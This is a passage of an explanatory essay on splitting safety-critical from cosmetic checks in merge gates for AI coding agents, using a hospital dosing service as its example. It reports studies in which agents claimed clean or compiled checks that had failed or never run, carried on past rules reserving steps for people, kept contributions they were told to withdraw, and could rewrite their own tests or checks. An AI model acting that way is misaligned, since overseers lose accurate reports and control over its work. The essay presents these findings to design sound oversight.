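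EPSS's record with vulnerabilities that attackers later used is more worrying. Koscinski and colleagues checked the EPSS scores of all 1,226 vulnerabilities then in CISA's catalogue, using the scores from the start of each month before CISA added them. Only 19.9% had ever reached a score of 50%, and 22.4% had no score at all.

But a threshold of 50% is very demanding. If random guessing scores about 0.025 on Empirical Security's test, attackers presumably exploited about 2.5% of the vulnerabilities in it, so a vulnerability with an EPSS score of 10% would be four times as likely as average to be exploited. The test also covers versions of EPSS older than the current one, and it does not show how many unexploited vulnerabilities EPSS correctly rated low. Still, the test shows that a gate should not wait for a high EPSS score before treating a vulnerability as dangerous.

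The catalogue that Koscinski and colleagues used also has gaps. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of attacks on about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month, roughly ten times the number of entries in the catalogue. Jacobs works on EPSS, and the two sources may define exploitation differently. Even so, a vulnerability's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that it is safe.

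Likelihood scores can also mislead an organisation whose attackers have unusual motives. Hellsten and colleagues compared four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network that attackers disrupted in 2015, and found that the systems disagreed substantially. Equipment in power substations gets very low EPSS scores because criminals can rarely make money from attacking it, but an attacker who wants to cut off the electricity does not need to make money.

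EPSS scores also change quickly. Hellsten and colleagues cite earlier research in which an average of 677 vulnerabilities changed score each day. If a merge rule used EPSS alone, the same code could pass one day and fail the next.

### How full is the top tier?

Too many vulnerabilities get high scores, though the problem is milder than at the Milford Haven refinery, where most alarms had high priority. Empirical Security says that a rule to fix everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more can cover over half of all published vulnerabilities. The company has an interest in this claim because it promotes EPSS as the alternative, but Koscinski and colleagues found much the same in their sample, where more than half of the 600 vulnerabilities were in the top three of ten CVSS steps.

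Finer scores do not necessarily help, because many vulnerabilities tie. When Koscinski and colleagues tried to select the top 20 vulnerabilities by CVSS score, they got 198, because so many tied with the twentieth. EPSS had the opposite problem, because the top three steps that contained any vulnerabilities held only four in total.

SSVC came closest to a useful spread of ratings, but only when the researchers assumed that each vulnerability would have a medium impact on the organisation. They could not know the actual impact on a particular organisation, so they calculated results for low, medium and high impact. With medium impact, SSVC advised immediate action on 8 of the 600 vulnerabilities and placed 37 in the top three of its four levels. With high impact, more than half were in the top levels.

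SSVC's advice on the 13 vulnerabilities in the sample that attackers were known to have used depended heavily on the answer about impact. It advised immediate action on none of them if the impact was low, on 8 if it was medium and on all 13 if it was high. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of at least 7, but this is less impressive given that over half of the whole sample scored that high.

The ratings may be correct even when many items fall in the top tier. Microsoft's monthly updates may contain many serious vulnerabilities, and a hospital may have good reason to rate most of its systems as high-impact. But a gate that blocks on High would then stop work so often that separating out the cosmetic checks would help little. The team chooses the checks for an agent's own code and can keep the top tier small, as with the dosing service, where 3 of 43 checks are safety-critical. It has much less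 control over how many vulnerabilities outsiders report in the components it uses.

### Dangerous faults that look cosmetic

Some faults look cosmetic but change what a program does or how people read its output. Three well-known cases involve invisible characters, indentation and how a number is written.

Text can contain invisible control characters that change the order in which a screen displays it. They exist so that a document can mix left-to-right languages, such as English, with right-to-left ones, such as Arabic. In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of Cambridge showed that an attacker could hide these characters in a program's comments and quoted text, so that a reviewer sees the code in one order and the computer reads it in another. On the dosing service, a line that rejects excessive doses could look like active code to a reviewer when the computer treats it as part of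 a comment and ignores it. A check for unusual characters would detect them, but a team might easily file it with the checks for stray spaces and tabs.

In February 2014, Apple fixed a flaw in the code its devices used to verify the identity of secure websites. The code ran a series of steps, each followed by an instruction to jump to the end if the step had failed. One of these instructions appeared twice in a row, and the second copy ran even when the step had succeeded, so the program skipped the final check of the website's signature and reported success. An attacker on the same network could impersonate a secure site and read what people sent to it.

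Both copies had the same indentation, so the second also appeared to depend on the step. A check for misleading indentation would have flagged the line, and the widely used GCC compiler added such a warning two years later. An automatic formatter might have been less useful. It would have moved the second copy to the left, where its true effect is easier to see, but the instruction would still have run. If nobody looked at the line afterward, the formatter would have removed the cosmetic finding without fixing the flaw. A team that automatically formats an agent's code to reduce the number of findings takes a small risk of hiding a flaw this way.

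In the third case, people read the program's output. A computer treats 1 and 1.0 as the same number, but someone reading a prescription may miss the decimal point in "1.0 mg" and give 10 mg, ten times the dose. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, therefore bans trailing zeros in medication orders. It also requires a zero before the decimal point, since ".5 mg" can look like "5 mg".

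A style rule could even cause this fault. Suppose one of the dosing service's cosmetic checks requires every number to have one decimal place so that columns line up. The agent would satisfy the check by printing "1.0 mg" on medication labels, which is dangerous, although the same rule is harmless in a table of server response times. The team therefore has to consider where the output goes before assigning the rule to a tier.

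These cases are famous because they are unusual, and they don't show how often a finding about form conceals a danger. Among thousands of findings about line length and import order, the share that do is probably tiny. The cases are a reason to move a few particular checks (for invisible characters, misleading indentation, code that can never run, and the format of doses) into the safety-critical tier, but a poor reason to let all 40 cosmetic checks block the work.

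### How minor faults combine

Most schemes rate each fault separately, although an attacker can combine several. In April 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, said that a vulnerability with a CVSS score of 6.5 that criminals combine with others in ransomware attacks is more dangerous in practice than one scored 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks.

For example, suppose the dosing service has two flaws, both scored with CVSS. One is an error page, open to anyone, that reveals the password of an ordinary staff account. A rater who regards this as a minor leak would score it 5.3. The other flaw lets anyone with an ordinary account overwrite the maximum doses, and it scores 6.5 because the attacker must log in first. Both scores are Medium, so a gate that blocks only High findings would pass both flaws. Together, though, they let anyone on the internet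 change the doses, just like the flaw that scored 7.5 at the start.

Minor flaws can combine in a similar way without an attacker. Suppose the misnamed variable "dose_mg", which holds micrograms, also has an outdated comment about its unit, and a test checks the dose against a limit for only one sample patient. None of these flaws changes a dose today. But an agent that later edits the calculation may rely on the name, get no correction from the comment, and produce a dose that is wrong by a factor of a thousand yet still passes the test.

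CVSS guidance lets an analyst score a chain of vulnerabilities as a single attack, but someone has to notice the chain first. Checking every combination of findings soon becomes impractical, since 40 findings form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Working backwards from the harm is more feasible. For instance, a reviewer could list every way to change a maximum dose, then look for findings involved in any of them.

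Hellsten and colleagues make a related point about industrial networks, where the damage from an attack often depends less on the severity of any one vulnerability than on whether a weak machine connects two parts of the network. A fault in an agent's code may likewise matter because of what it connects to. A reviewer who sees only the High findings could not notice that two Medium ones lead to the same dose table.

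## How can the two kinds of check be separated, and how would one test the result?

Chemical plants have long kept safety systems apart from the equipment that runs the process, and a separated gate can borrow from this design. A control system might hold the pressure in a tank at its target, while a separate protective system acts only if the pressure passes a safe limit, when it shuts the process down. Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls for enough independence that one fault, such as a power failure, does not disable both systems.

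The guidance treats alarms in a similar way. Safety alarms should look different from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay visible while active, and operators should have a simple written response to each. Events that don't deserve an operator's attention should not trigger an alarm, though a log may record them. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to act correctly on one demand in ten, and on one in a hundred at best. A team that relies on a person to respond to a dosing finding should probably not assume a lower failure rate.

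Separation costs money, and its value depends on the hazard. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry body, wrote guidance for buyers because products that combine control and safety may weaken the separation that an international standard requires. But the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, accepts that most non-power reactors can be safe enough without a separate protection system, though high-power test reactors may need one. By the same reasoning, a team whose agent maintains a canteen menu may not need a separate gate.

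The comparison with industrial plants has limits. Plants separate their systems mainly so that one fault can't disable both, whereas the main reason to separate review checks is to protect people's attention and agents' priorities. Shutting down a plant usually makes it safer, but blocking a change leaves the old software running, which may be more dangerous than the new version. Unlike a boiler, which can't change its own pressure limit, a coding agent may also be able to rewrite the checks on its work.

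### Sort the checks by the harm of a miss

For each check, the team asks what could happen if the fault it looks for got through and nobody noticed for a month. On the dosing service, the team moves four of the 40 apparently cosmetic checks, such as the one for invisible characters, into the safety-critical tier, which already had three. The team also adds a check that the service still gives correct doses for a set of known prescriptions, since an agent could otherwise pass by deleting the calculator. The gate now has eight safety-critical checks and 36 cosmetic ones. The same check may belong in different tiers for different files.

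A team can use past changes to test whether its sorting is sensible. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, used AI agents to turn one team's review comments into 57 checks, then applied them to about 500 merged pull requests. More than half of the pull requests would have failed at least one check. Of the roughly 700 issues found, reviewers had never raised 71%. Cate then looked for later bug fixes to the same lines. Of the 345 unraised issues that the agents could trace, 20 were followed by a fix, compared with about 17 expected at the rate for other new code. Blocking on all 57 checks would have stopped a lot of work for little visible benefit. However, the follow-up lasted six weeks at most, and a rare but serious fault might not surface in that time, so this kind of evidence isn't enough to justify moving a dose check down a tier.

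This step is likely to fail when people argue for moving findings to a lower tier. Someone waiting to merge a change has a reason to call a misleading variable name in it cosmetic, and may sometimes be right. The team should fix the tiers before it sees the change, and someone who is not waiting for the merge should decide any request to move a check. If a finding is harmless in one case, the team can record an override for that case without changing the check's tier.

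### Give the safety-critical checks their own decision

The gate reports one result for safety and one for form, and only the safety result can block a change. An ordinary program confirms that all eight safety-critical checks passed, so tidy code cannot make up for a failed dose check. A check that crashes or doesn't run counts as failed.

The gate must read these results directly from the checks, because an agent's own account may be wrong. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents from records of their work, describes unsupported or overstated validation in 13 of 32 reviews. Some agents reported clean checks after explicit failures, and others said that a program compiled when they had not compiled it.

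A team that uses an AI reviewer to produce the safety result can restrict the reviewer's instructions to safety. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) uses a prompt that limits the review to security failures and excludes style issues and unsupported speculation. The prompt is an example of how to set up a narrower review, but it isn't evidence that such a review catches more faults.

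A gate can also report a failure without stopping anything. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that an advisory review may record a rejection while still allowing the change to proceed. To test for this, the team can regularly submit a change that removes the maximum dose and confirm that nobody can merge it. HSE's guidance recommends similar tests for protective systems, especially those that cannot detect their own faults.

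### Keep the controls out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the whole code base can also raise the maximum dose in a test, move a check to a lower tier or add a comment that suppresses a finding. It may do so without trying to cheat, since correcting an outdated test is sometimes the right repair. The gate should therefore take its rules and expected doses from the approved version of the code, not from the version the agent proposes. It should also ignore comments that suppress safety-critical checks. A person must separately review any change to the rules.

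Telling the agent to leave some steps to people is not enough. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 issues from 49 open-source projects with written rules about AI contributions. When the file containing the relevant rule did not load automatically, the agents opened it in only 12 of 347 runs. When an agent broke a rule, the researchers sent it one message that named the rule and asked it to correct its work. The ranges below cover the four agents.

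| What the rule requires | Followed without help | Failures corrected after one message |
|---|---|---|
| Run certain checks | 4–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 55–97% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | 0–33% |
| Do not contribute AI-written code | 0% | 0–23% |

The agents readily added a step to their work when told to, but rarely gave up work they had already done. GPT-5.5 ran checks the most reliably, yet it kept its contribution in all 30 cases where it was asked in the message to withdraw it. Only nine or ten runs per agent tested whether it would leave a step to a person, so those figures are rough, and newer models may do better.

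On the dosing service, the team could let the agent run the dose tests itself and remind it if it forgets. A reminder may not be enough for the rule that a pharmacist must approve any new dose limit, because the agent might carry on without approval. Yang and colleagues recommend enforcing such rules outside the agent, for example by requiring human review or adding a check that blocks the merge.

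### Deal with cosmetic faults before the approver sees them

A formatter can fix layout, and the gate can return the remaining cosmetic findings to the agent. The approver then sees the corrected change and perhaps one line stating how many cosmetic faults the agent fixed, because an unusually untidy change may deserve a closer look.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against 823 rules from 12 open-source projects. About two thirds of the rules concerned documentation, style and tests. The agents solved over 80% of the tasks on average but broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. If breaches were independent, a change subject to five such rules would break at least one 94% of the time. Giving the agents all the rules in one file raised compliance by only about nine percentage points.

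Immediate correction seems to work better than instructions. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a tool that checks the outside packages an agent wants to use. If the agent asks for an outdated version, the tool blocks the edit and names the latest one, and the agent tries again before any person sees the code. In runs where the agent first chose an outdated version, Claude Opus 5.5 ended on the latest one in 39 of 42, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 52 of 54. An outdated package can be a security risk, so this check is not cosmetic, but the same method would suit a cosmetic one, such as a naming rule.

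Some of the old versions were deliberate choices to keep the package compatible with other software. An agent should therefore be able to decline a cosmetic fix and log its reason.

Repairing cosmetic faults can introduce serious ones. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer made 508 findings, 75 of them blocking, on 20 specifications, task files and other documents. The instructions were to review each document once, after which the agent would fix the blocking findings and pass the rest to the user. Even so, 30 repeat reviews each followed a report with no blocking findings, and six of them produced new blocking findings. The revisions may have caused these faults, or the earlier reviews may have missed them. The dosing service's gate should therefore run the safety-critical checks twice, once before the formatter, which can hide a suspicious line, and again after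 the last cosmetic repair. A limit of one or two rounds stops the agent from polishing indefinitely.

Cosmetic findings that the agent doesn't fix can pile up unread in the log until nobody would notice a useful one. The team could give each finding an expiry date and review each check every few months. If developers rarely fix a check's findings and nothing bad follows, the team can delete that check.

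### Send uncertain findings to a person

Some findings don't fit either tier. An AI reviewer may flag a possible dose error without being able to demonstrate it, or two tools may rate the severity of a finding differently. The gate should treat such a finding as potentially serious and send it to a person, because checking a false alarm takes a few minutes, while dismissing a real error could do much more harm.

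Meta uses a similar rule to decide which changes can merge without human review. In its RADAR system, described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), a model first estimates the chance that a change will cause an incident. An AI reviewer then reads the change and can approve it only if every part is of a safe kind, such as formatting or added tests, and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a possible logic error, rules out automatic approval.

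RADAR had reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of this difference is expected, because RADAR selects low-risk changes, which would have caused few incidents under human review too.

If too many findings go to people, they may start approving them by habit. To prevent this, the team can track how often each check's escalated findings turn out to be right, and improve or retire a check that keeps escalating harmless ones. The team can also use the agent's record to decide which changes need human approval. Meta's coding agent works from prewritten instructions for each type of task, and a set of instructions qualifies for RADAR only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days. On the dosing service, an agent with a clean record on report layouts could merge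 layout changes without human approval, but every change to the dose calculation would still need it.

### Set an error limit for the blocking tier

A serious subject is not enough to justify a blocking check, because the check also has to be right often enough. Suppose a needless block costs C, a missed fault costs H, and a finding is right with probability p. Blocking is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

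If a missed overdose is 99 times as bad as a needless block, the team should block even when only slightly more than 1% of findings are right. But this assumes that someone examines every blocked change properly, and few people would keep doing so if 99 findings in 100 were wrong. So in practice the limit on wrong findings has to be much stricter, perhaps 50% for the dosing service.

Before a new check can block anything, the team runs it silently on past and current changes and inspects a sample of its findings. If 5 of 20 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. This is just enough evidence to show that the error rate is below a limit of 50%, but far too little to show that it is below 10%.

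The top tier tends to grow, because every incident gives someone a reason to add a check, and whoever removes one takes the blame if the fault recurs. If each check independently fires on 2% of harmless changes, going from three checks to eight means the gate blocks about 15% of harmless changes instead of 6%. The team can cap this share at, say, 10%, so that anyone who wants to add a check beyond that limit must first make the existing ones more accurate or move one to a lower tier.

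The team should not remove a check just because it rarely fires, since the fault it detects may be rare. They can test whether the check still works by planting that fault in a test copy of the code.

### Record who overrides and why

The person who can quickly release a blocked change should be neither the agent nor whoever is waiting for it. An override record for the dosing service might look like this:

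| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | Maximum-dose check: limit for one drug doubled |
| Released by | Pharmacist on call |
| Reason | Hospital approved the higher limit on 3 May; decision attached |
| Evidence opened | Changed lines, test results, hospital decision |
| Applies to | This change only |
| Later outcome | No incident or reversal after 90 days |

Limiting the override to one change matters because old suppressions can hide new faults. The record of what the pharmacist opened helps show whether they considered the override or made it by reflex.

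The reasons are likely to become meaningless, as they did at the Japanese hospital where nearly every doctor chose "others". A specific question, such as "What makes this dose safe?", is harder to answer by reflex than a menu of reasons. A second person can read a random sample of dismissed findings each month and decide whether each was wrong, correct but acceptable to dismiss, or correct and wrongly dismissed. If many findings are wrong, the check needs work. If people often wrongly dismiss correct findings, they may need training, clearer messages or more time. The team should not use the log to punish people for overriding checks, because those people will then write reasons that protect themselves.

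### Does it help to direct reviewers' attention?

A separated gate shows approvers what to look at first, which many developers already try to work out for themselves. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% of those asked about attention said they concentrate on selected parts of a pull request, 36% said they judge a change's risk before deciding how closely to read it, and 38% said they hold back comments on lesser issues. AI reviewers don't always help developers prioritize. Of those asked, 42% said that AI comments were nitpicking at least half the time, and 54% said that AI reviewers missed important issues at least half the time.

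When developers ranked the ways they had used to manage their attention, they placed selective reading level with allowing more time for review. The most popular change to workflow and organisation was having authors review their own work, with or without AI, before asking for a human review. This supports dealing with cosmetic faults before the approver sees the change. Newman and colleagues caution that strategies developers find helpful may not improve review outcomes.

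They also warn that directing reviewers' attention may make them worse at finding faults on their own, and suggest that tools could show how uncertain their guidance is. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) makes a related proposal, developed with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 professionals. Tools would show risk and confidence for each segment of a change, since a language model presents all its code with the same apparent confidence. On the dosing service, the approver could see the eight safety results alongside a list of the dose-related lines that no check covers. Without that list, the approver might take eight green ticks to mean that nothing is left to find.

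### Name someone responsible for safety

Dividing up the checks can leave nobody responsible for the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this problem among AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, a single agent or a team of nine had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

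Teams of agents often chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two other models.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. Making one agent the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to edit any part of it, helped more. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. The table shows the estimated gain over an ordinary team across all five models.

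| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 |
| Team with safety specification | 15 |
| Team with safety lead | 26 |
| Team with both | 32 |

The researchers attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the finished program and noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the results less well in a second task, a news recommender. In that task, the combined approach still brought most models close to the single agent.

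A higher score in this experiment meant treating more patients at greater cost, so the score measures how agents weighed two goals, not whether they noticed a fault. The study tested only Claude models and included no cosmetic checks. Still, the study suggests that the dosing service needs a named owner for its safety tier who tests the whole service and can act on what they find. If an agent does this job, the gate should remain outside its control.

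### The missing experiment

To find out whether separation helps, researchers could show two groups of reviewers the same changes and findings in different formats. In the mixed format, reviewers see one list and must resolve or override every finding before the change can merge. In the separated format, only the safety-critical findings block the merge, and the cosmetic ones are in a second list that reviewers may ignore. The code must be identical in both formats, including its cosmetic faults, because otherwise tidier code could explain any difference in the results. A third group could see no cosmetic findings, which would show whether moving them to a second list works as well as removing them.

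The researchers assign each reviewer to one format at random, because reviewers who used both might carry a habit from the mixed format into the separated one and hide the effect. Some of the changes contain a planted serious fault. In half of these, a correct finding points to the fault, which shows whether reviewers heed serious findings. In the other half, no finding points to it, which shows whether reviewers still find faults the checks miss. The test runs on a copy of the service, and reviewers know beforehand that some faults may be planted.

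The main measure is detection, the share of planted faults that a reviewer stops. The researchers also record how often reviewers override correct safety findings and how often they override false ones, because a reviewer who blocks everything would otherwise look careful. Repair effort covers reviewers' time, the number of attempts an agent needs to get through the gate, and the cost of those attempts. Agents can take the same test with a limit of one or two attempts, so they must choose which findings to fix. Hidden tests then show whether the repaired service still gives correct doses.

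Suppose reviewers stop 60% of planted faults in the mixed format and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 75%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of planted faults in each group:

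n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25] / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

Each group therefore needs about 150 planted faults. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 per group, so a small experiment could easily miss a modest benefit. If the researchers want the same precision separately for faults with and without a finding, they need about 150 of each kind per group.

The formula assumes that the results are independent, as they roughly would be if each reviewer saw one planted fault. Results from the same person tend to be alike, because some people are more careful than others. If each reviewer sees m faults and the correlation between their results is r, the researchers must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With a correlation of 0.1, the requirements are:

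| Planted faults per reviewer | Planted faults per group | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 149 |
| 5 | 209 | 42 |
| 10 | 283 | 29 |

Recruiting enough people is feasible. A two-group experiment with one planted fault per reviewer would need 298 people, and *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports on 1,788 reviews by 447 Microsoft engineers, four each. But four reviews per person can only show whether cosmetic findings distract people at the time, because a habit of overriding findings would take longer to form. If one change in 20 contained a planted fault, a reviewer would have to examine 100 changes to see five, which probably means running the experiment over several weeks of normal work.

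Separating the checks could help reviewers catch more of the serious faults that the checks flag, but fewer of those they miss. Suppose separation raises detection of flagged faults from 60% to 75% but lowers detection of unflagged faults from 50% to 40%, because reviewers focus on what the gate flags. If the checks flag 90% of serious faults, reviewers would catch about 72% of all serious faults with the separated gate and 59% with the mixed one. If the checks flag only 30%, reviewers would catch about 51% with the separated gate and 53% with the mixed one. In this example, separation helps only if the checks flag more than 40% of serious faults, so a team would need to measure what share its own checks flag before applying the result.
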